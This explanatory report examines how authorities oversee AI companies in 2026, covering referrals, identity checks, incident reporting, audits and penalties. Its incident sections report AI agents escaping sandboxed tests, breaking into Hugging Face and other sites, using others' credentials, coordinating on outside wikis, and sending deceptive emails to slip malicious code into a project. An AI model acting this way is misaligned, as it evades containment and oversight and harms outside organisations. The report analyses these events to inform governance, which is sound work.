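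OpenAI then made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say how many led to arrests, how many concerned a specific person or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the threshold for referrals is now too high or too low. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any of these figures.

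A referral can lead to detention. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies the accusation, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed and not ChatGPT's replies. Without that context, fiction may look like a plan.

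In Florida, a woman who used Claude as a diary faces a felony charge after Anthropic reported a threatening entry. According to Business Today, the offence requires the writer to have sent or posted the threat where another person could view it. A court may have to decide whether a private chat meets this condition just because a company's staff can read flagged messages. Anthropic's policy allows it to disclose information in an emergency to prevent death or serious injury. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company made two such reports within six weeks without publishing a threshold for them.

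Florida is also investigating whether OpenAI itself committed a crime. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* reports that in the hours before the attack, the suspect asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, how the country would react to a shooting there and how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention. OpenAI identified the suspect's account after the attack and gave the information to the police.

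Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal inquiry in spring 2026. State law lets prosecutors charge anyone who aids or counsels a crime as if they had committed it, and Uthmeier says a person who gave the same answers would face a murder charge. His office has demanded OpenAI's policies on threats and on cooperation with the police. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that are widely available online and did not encourage the attack, as Fox Business' *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect in deadly campus shooting* reports.

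The inquiry covers two possible failings. ChatGPT may have given answers it should have withheld, which would call for a better technical safeguard. OpenAI may also have failed to warn someone, which would have required it to notice the pattern and have a person assess it within hours. A criminal case over either would be difficult, because helping with a crime normally requires knowledge of it and an intention to help, and the replies came from software. Uthmeier has since called for new laws imposing criminal penalties on companies whose AI products aid crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Florida is also suing OpenAI in a separate civil case.

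A legal duty to report would make the threshold public and the same for every company. To limit over-reporting of the kind seen in banking, the law could also require human review, ask companies to send the whole exchange, and make them publish how many reports proved useful.

### Checking identity before granting access

A company can also verify users' identities before letting them use its riskiest functions. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some developers to show a government identity document before they can use certain advanced models. They can use the same document to verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026, OpenAI added the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets security professionals who verify their identity do work that the usual safeguards might block.

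Identity checks make bans harder to evade, because a new name is harder to obtain than a new email address, and they give police a lead. They can also make flags more reliable. Suppose 50,000 verified people may use a model's hacking abilities and 1 in 1,000 of them is malicious. The detector from the earlier example would flag about 50 malicious users and 50 harmless ones, so half of its flags would be right. The real result would probably be worse, because legitimate security work looks much like an attack. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of these users, only about 5% of its flags would be right, but staff could review all 1,000 or so flags by hand.

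Stolen accounts weaken identity checks. For about three weeks, one of the criminals in Anthropic's September report used a victim's stolen API key, a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. An identity check would have pointed to the victim.

A company that has not checked who its users are may also be unable to obey an order that covers only some of them. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site. Collecting identity documents from every user would avoid this problem, but it would intrude on privacy in a way that is hard to justify for ordinary questions. Requiring the checks only for dangerous functions would affect far fewer people.

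### Models that no company watches

None of these methods works on open-weight models that people run privately, because no company sees the requests. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its refusals. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations favours Chinese open-weight models run locally, and says it does not know why the operators it caught used ChatGPT instead.

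Open-weight models are only slightly less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. These are averages over many abilities, and the gap may be wider or narrower for hacking or biology. If it stays at a few months, monitoring and identity checks, like compute rules, only delay misuse. Software companies could use closed models during that delay to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

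Some users of open-weight models can still be monitored and banned. The largest of these models have around a trillion parameters and need a server with several expensive chips, so many people rent access from a hosting company. That company can screen requests and ban customers much as OpenAI does, if it has a reason to under the law or its own policy.

Websites that distribute models can remove those made for abuse. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models built to imitate real people, mostly women. These variants had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Many were on the model-sharing site Civitai, which banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The ban made such models harder to find, but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

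Criminal law can punish what someone does with a model's output, regardless of who runs the model. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Police can start an investigation from the victim, the published image or the payment, and don't need a record of the prompt. This works less well for a weapon made in secret, because the first evidence may be the attack.

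## How do authorities learn of incidents inside AI companies?

AI companies test their most capable models in-house before releasing them. Chip counts and user records show little of what happens in those tests, so authorities rely on the company to report an incident, an outside auditor to find it, or an employee to come forward. In 2026 AI agents repeatedly broke out of tests and got into other organisations' computer systems. Several of these cases became public by a fourth route, when a victim or an independent researcher noticed something strange.

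### What companies have to report

The EU and California require developers to report certain incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The EU's reporting deadlines for general-purpose models come from a voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act itself sets no fixed deadline.

| Rule | What a developer has to report | Deadline |
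|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | No fixed limit, but without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
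| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The fixed reporting periods start when the developer learns of the incident or, under the EU code, when it learns that its model was involved. A developer that doesn't know what its agents are doing can therefore leave an incident unreported without missing a deadline.

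The definitions also leave gaps. In California, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk (roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage) and some cases where a model deceives its developer. An agent that breaks into another company and steals passwords may fall outside all of these.

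### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet. But the models found flaws in Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and got online through it. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and broke in using passwords and access keys that its users had accidentally left exposed.

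The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed what |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious scanning of its research network. Staff trace it to a hacking test and decide not to stop the test. |
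| 5 July | After the package server fails, staff discover that someone has taken it over, and shut it down. OpenAI resumes the tests two days later with new restrictions. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through another flaw. OpenAI does not notice. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion within days. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told the police. It does not know whose model was behind it. |
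| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert about its own network but sees no link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warns Hugging Face, which has already replaced two of them. OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

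Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that an earlier timeline, which OpenAI presented at a security conference, dated the company's first call to Hugging Face to 16 July. Whichever date is right, OpenAI did not suspect that its own agents were the attackers when it first contacted the victim.

OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, sooner than any of the fixed deadlines would have required. But eight weeks had already passed between the first sighting of the message board and the discovery on 20 July. One team knew about the board, but when OpenAI repaired the server in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

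A duty to report near misses might have helped. If OpenAI had been required to report the takeover it found on 5 July within five days, its report would have been due on 10 July, a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An authority would have had little time to act, but it could at least have asked why the tests were running again.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes how existing rules handled the case. California officials said the case did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The brief recommends that reporting duties cover near misses and anything models do during training, testing and internal use,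 and that the rules specify which data developers have to preserve.

It also recommends a more reliable way to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but could not tell which model had carried them out. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the link because both had found the same stolen credentials and the name of OpenAI's server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. Agents could carry an identifier in their internet traffic, although an agent that evades its other controls might also remove the identifier.

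During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

### Incidents that surfaced late

OpenAI's agents had also been active on a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in ten years. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by the agents there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode for weeks. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged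 that it had not disclosed the episode.

Independent researchers then traced the agents to 12 more websites, Fortune (2026) reported. On a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, the agents had made nearly 30 edits to leave each other useful links. They had also used other people's access codes to get data from a public FBI crime database. These acts did little damage, and probably none would count as a serious incident under the rules above. But they showed that agents were coordinating outside OpenAI's systems, which a regulator would have wanted to know well before September.

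The delay was longer in Australia. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the incident was reported on 10 September, 84 days later. How much of that time counts against a developer under a reporting law depends on when the developer found out about the incident.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its past test runs and found that its models, too, had breached real systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 30 July it disclosed break-ins at three organisations during tests that went back to April. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed them at the time, so a faster reporting deadline would not have helped, but a duty to search test records regularly would have.

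The UK AI Security Institute handled its own incident much faster. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that agents the institute was testing between 25 and 28 July took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it invented identities and sent deceptive emails to persuade a developer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute's security team spotted unusual traffic leaving the network, contained the incident within about an hour and published a report on 4 August. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because 122 runs are far easier to watch than a large company's research network. However, OpenAI also had an alarm in June, and its staff let the test continue.

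Two outside companies that test models for OpenAI have also found problems. OpenAI reported that each company had identified an incident in which the models went beyond the limits of a test and reached the public internet.

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports on unexpected behaviour from the previous six months and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out what it will disclose voluntarily. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that two weeks later the company said it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations. The notices covered cases in which its models had bypassed an organisation's security, might have disrupted an online service or had otherwise harmed a website. Some recipients may not have known about the incidents until then.

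Authorities with a legal right to incident reports still lacked full information in November. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the AI Act requires, but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The Commission had therefore sent both companies more questions on 6 November. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that the companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their agents were doing.

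All these duties apply to companies that build frontier models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this is too narrow. They point to an experiment at the University of Toronto in which freely available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread from device to device. If such a worm escaped, no developer might know about it, let alone have a duty to report it. They therefore want an independent system for reporting incidents.

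### Washington asks for prompt reports

The US had no general federal requirement to report AI incidents when another case emerged in October 2026. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

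The case became the first test for the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had set up earlier that month to coordinate AI policy. Its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They did not say what would happen to a company that reported late. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to make recommendations. One of its vice-chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is designing a system for companies to warn the government of break-ins and other incidents. The chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said the task force was considering making such reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk.

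On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies' definition of a control incident would have covered most of the summer's cases. As summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has imposed. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Neither definition requires an injury. On this reading, OpenAI's agents had caused a control incident by late May, when they got around the ban on internet access.

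The definition excludes actions that an attacker causes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The exclusion makes sense for working out what went wrong, but it would be a poor basis for a reporting duty because, in the first hours of an incident, a company often can't tell whether someone hijacked its agent or the agent misbehaved on its own.

### Outside audits

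An auditor can check whether a company's reports are complete if the company cannot decide where the auditor looks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' behaviour. They produced 91 pages, more than twice as many as OpenAI's own report. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the message board in May, the alert that staff dismissed in June, and the takeover of the package server, which began on 26 June but was not discovered by staff until 5 July. An outside review of those weeks could have judged whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped the tests, a more uncomfortable question for the company than how its agents cooperated.

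The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat described earlier shows how much an auditor's honesty can depend on who picks and pays them. The AI Act requires providers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing, but a provider that can choose its experts can avoid the strictest ones. Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

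The case for the SB 813 model is that a government regulator would be too slow for AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies and let them compete. Developers that chose to join would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return nobody could sue them for injuries caused by users who misuse their models. The bodies could try different standards and methods of checking, so that everyone would learn which work best.

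A developer free to choose among certifiers has a reason to pick the most lenient, though Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. Ball's legal shield also covers only misuse by users. A developer whose own agents broke into another company would get no protection, so the scheme offers little extra reason to be open about cases like Hugging Face.

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on audits too. Leading AI companies promised to monitor their models' abilities through internal teams, work with independent auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the process. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the White House said in early December that the companies would have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and that the committee would meet by 31 January 2027. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has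 no legal force. The companies hire the auditors themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did.

Annual audits can miss a lot. The agents took about two days to break into Hugging Face, and their test environment changed several times that month. Evaluators working inside a company could see alerts as they arrive and ask why staff had let a test continue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such embedded evaluators in September 2026. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. The evaluators' value will depend on whether they may report to a regulator without the company's permission and whether the company can remove them.

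A government could also do the checking itself, but the American body for this is small. The Commerce Department's centre for AI testing receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its assessments, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and money.

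### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor does. Someone at OpenAI saw the message board in May. If that person had been worried enough to tell a regulator, the authorities could have found out roughly seven weeks before Hugging Face did.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

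These protections might not have covered an employee who reported the message board, because a few agents exchanging notes about a missing file did not look like a catastrophe. The California rule also lists whom an employee may tell, and the list does not include private auditors.

That omission matters given a dispute at OpenAI. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting recounted by Duball. One of the three confirmed that they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the review of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust that its work requires.

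Both accounts may be accurate. A company has good reason to keep some information from outsiders, such as model weights or flaws it has not yet fixed, and an auditor may need information that the company would rather withhold. Whatever the merits of this case, other employees have learned that they can lose their jobs for talking to an auditor. A regulator could reduce uncertainty by requiring every audit contract to state what information the auditor may see, and by protecting employees who provide that information.

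### Reporting without fear of punishment

Penalties for incidents can discourage the reports that authorities depend on. Suppose a developer discovers a break-in that nobody else has noticed. It will pay $100 million in fines if it reports the incident, and there is a 20% chance that someone will find out if it doesn't. Keeping quiet costs less on average unless the penalty for a concealed incident exceeds $500 million (20% of which is $100 million). Halving the fine for reported incidents would halve this threshold. The real threshold is probably higher, because a developer that reports an incident may also lose customers.

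A developer can avoid finding incidents it would have to report by not searching its test records. Anthropic's review in July found three previously unknown break-ins, and a company that expected a large fine for each might not have started such a review.

American aviation deals with the same problem by offering limited immunity. A pilot who breaks a safety rule by mistake can report it within ten days to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names and looks for dangers that other pilots should know about. If the regulator learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it does not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with another recorded violation in the previous five years.

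Regulators could apply part of this to AI by waiving fines for accidental near misses that a developer reports promptly, while still requiring it to repair the fault and compensate anyone it harmed. GovAI recommends trying out such a safe harbour. Anonymity would be much harder to copy because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A report describing an unusual model or test could identify even an unnamed company. Developers also have more to gain than pilots from hiding a mistake, because the records of an AI test usually stay with the developer, while air traffic controllers may have seen a pilot's mistake on their screens.

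In November, a month after its warning about late reports, the Super Intelligence Force discussed legal protection for companies, but accounts differ on which companies it wanted to protect. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says members discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise describes relief for companies whose defences an AI attack has overwhelmed. But Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on Bloomberg's, says officials wanted agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents.

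Relief for victims barely weakens deterrence, since a victim such as a bank already has strong reasons to keep attackers out. But giving relief to the developer whose agents carried out the attack removes part of its reason to prevent the next one. If developers are to receive relief, the aviation conditions are a sensible minimum. The developer must report promptly, must not have acted deliberately, and must lose the protection if it lets the same thing happen again.

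## What penalties can authorities impose, and what have they done so far?

California has been able to penalise frontier developers under its AI safety law since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine them under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. By early December, neither had announced a fine against a frontier developer under these laws. Authorities had instead sent questions, demanded testimony and gone to court, mostly under laws passed long before ChatGPT was released.

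### What the laws allow

| Law and enforcer | Who is covered | Maximum penalty | Other powers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 93 and 101 (European Commission) | Providers of general-purpose AI models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Evaluate a model, require safeguards, restrict its sale, have it withdrawn or recalled | 2 August 2026 |
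| EU AI Act, Article 99 (AI Office and national authorities) | Companies that sell or use a banned AI system | 7% of turnover or €35 million | Order changes, withdrawal or recall | August 2025 for the first bans, 2 December 2026 for nudification systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 (same authorities) | Companies that break other rules for AI systems | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same | August 2026 for labelling, December 2027 or later for high-risk systems |
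| California's SB 53 (attorney general) | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | None in the law itself | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (attorney general) | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Filings with a new state office | 1 January 2027 |
| California's unfair competition law (attorney general) | Any business | $2,500 per violation | Court orders, return of money and profits | Long in force |
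| Florida's unfair practices law (attorney general) | Any business | $10,000 per violation | Court orders, damages | Long in force |

Illinois's SB 315 will add yearly outside audits from 2028. A bill proposed by US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would set a federal penalty of $250,000 per violation per day.

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. GPT-6 is a model, and ChatGPT, the service built on it, is a system. The Commission can fine a model's provider for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, and for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it must first present its preliminary findings and hear the company. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Act will not apply until August 2027 to models that were on the market before 2 August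 2025.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems in July 2026. The AI Office alone now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is about $6.8 million a day.

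SB 53, by contrast, lets each developer write most of its own rules. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. A developer is large if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has yearly revenue above $500 million. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, so a user or rival who spots a breach can complain but can't seek the penalty in court.

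### Why an order can cost more than a fine

A fine of 3% of yearly turnover equals about 11 days of sales. If a developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, an order to leave the EU market would cost it the same amount of revenue after 55 days, and the loss would continue until the Commission lifted the order. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which equals about ten and a half minutes of sales for a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover. The Schatz–Warner penalty for a year-long violation would be $91 million, or 16 hours of the same company's sales.

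An authority that issues an order also doesn't have to estimate how large a penalty must be. It can require the company to fix the fault, and can leave the restriction in place until the company does.

Disgorgement, which makes a company surrender its profits from a breach, removes the financial reason for the breach, so any fine on top is a net loss to the company. But a court has to decide which profits came from the breach. That is hard when a developer is accused of testing its models carelessly, because customers pay for the finished product. A company that still spends more than it earns may have no profits to surrender.

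Orders have drawbacks too. Withdrawing a model hurts hospitals, schools and businesses that rely on it and have done nothing wrong, so a regulator will hesitate to use this power and a court will want strong evidence. Withdrawal from sale also does not affect a model that a developer uses or tests in-house, where the incidents of 2026 began.

The Commission also has limited direct power over models. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it "may request" that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine with the same 3% cap. The daily penalties in the Omnibus apply to systems, so the Commission may find it easier to put pressure on OpenAI over ChatGPT than over the model it runs on. A provider can also avoid a request by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

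### The record to early December 2026

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Government decision, challenged in court |
| 1 June | Florida sues OpenAI and its chief executive | Allegation |
| June | The US government places export controls on two Anthropic models | Government decision |
| Late August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information | Inquiry |
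| September | The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 | Allegation by a private group |
| 14 October | Eight states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT | Allegation |
| 14 and 26 October | The Federal Trade Commission demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, then testimony from Anthropic | Inquiry |
| 6 November | The AI Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents | Inquiry |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Allegation |
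| 2 December | The European Commission questions Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps | Inquiry |

Only two of these measures imposed a cost by government decision. Both fell on Anthropic, and neither rested on a law about AI safety.

### Europe asks questions

Before August, the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, the model that had set off a debate about AI and hacking, but still did not have access to it. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

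The AI Office used its new powers within a month. In late August it sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. It sent one set to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluations and how the companies monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The requests are legally binding, and a company that ignores one or gives a misleading answer can be fined the full 3%.

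The Commission did not name the recipients of the first set at the time. On 9 October, a Swiss news agency report, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found these insufficient. One of the questions was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

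The AI Office was still analysing the replies when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic the more specific questions of 6 November described earlier. Virkkunen told ECO and other Portuguese media that the first step is always a request for information and that the Commission could also open investigations. The requests are therefore an inquiry, although several news outlets call them an investigation. The Commission has not accused either company of breaking the law.

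### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

If the Commission accuses OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, it will first have to show that the AI Act applied. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service". OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, so some lawyers conclude that the Act did not cover them.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different answer from a Commission official. The official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading would stop a developer from escaping the Act by keeping its most dangerous model in testing, where its attacks would do just as much harm to other people's systems. But the exemption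 depends on whether a company has released the model or started using it, and an escape doesn't change that. A court that reads the text literally may therefore side with the lawyers.

The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not apply because OpenAI's agents reached real systems. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", as the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya shows. However, the Act uses this phrase elsewhere for trials that a developer plans in advance, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents offline.

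A stronger argument may be that one of the models was no longer purely under test. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, and the break-in happened in July. If the preview was available in the EU and was essentially the same model, OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not yet placed that model on the market. It could still make this claim for the unreleased research model involved in the attack.

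Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes the related argument that the Act applies once a company puts a system to work internally, not only when customers get access. On this view, the Act could cover an unreleased model that a developer's engineers already use for their daily work, while a model that exists only in a laboratory test would remain exempt. The distinction could matter a great deal, because developers often use new models internally for weeks before releasing them. The EU's courts have not yet ruled on any of these readings.

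### The ban on nudification systems

The scope of the EU's newest ban is less open to dispute. It covers child sexual abuse material as well as the non-consensual sexual images described earlier. Users break the law only if they intend to make either, so someone who draws landscapes using a tool with weak safeguards does not violate it.

The highest fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so the typical maker of a nudification app would face a much smaller maximum fine. An app maker with a turnover of €2 million, for example, would pay at most €140,000. An order to take the app off the market would hurt the company far more than the fine.

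That may be why the Commission turned to the companies that distribute such apps. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading and how they stop users, including children, from downloading them (The Brussels Times, 2026). It sent the questions under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. In January, it had used the same law to open a formal investigation into the social network X over sexual images made with its Grok tool.

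Victims can also go to court themselves without waiting for a regulator. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as an adequate safeguard are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so early cases are likely to concern apps that openly advertise undressing people.

### Who does the checking in Europe

In the months before the AI Office's powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. These staff have to assess the information that the world's most advanced AI developers give them.

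A panel of independent scientists advises the AI Office and held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape control. The AI Office can also hire outside experts and auditors. When it finds that a company has broken the rules for AI systems, it can charge the company for the full cost of the case, including staff costs. But it cannot recover the cost of routine checks on companies that turn out to comply, and it needs the staff before it can win a case.

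A company that uses another firm's general-purpose model in its own product can also complain to the AI Office if the model's provider breaks the rules, for example by withholding technical documents. It may notice a problem that no regulator would, but it may be reluctant to accuse a supplier it depends on.

National authorities are supposed to supervise most other AI systems. EU countries had until August 2025 to designate them, and several missed the deadline. The Omnibus gives delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Where a country has no authority, nobody there can investigate a local company outside the AI Office's remit or fine it under Article 99. A nudification app based on another company's model could fall into this gap. Its victims would have to rely on the courts, the police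 or action by another country.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

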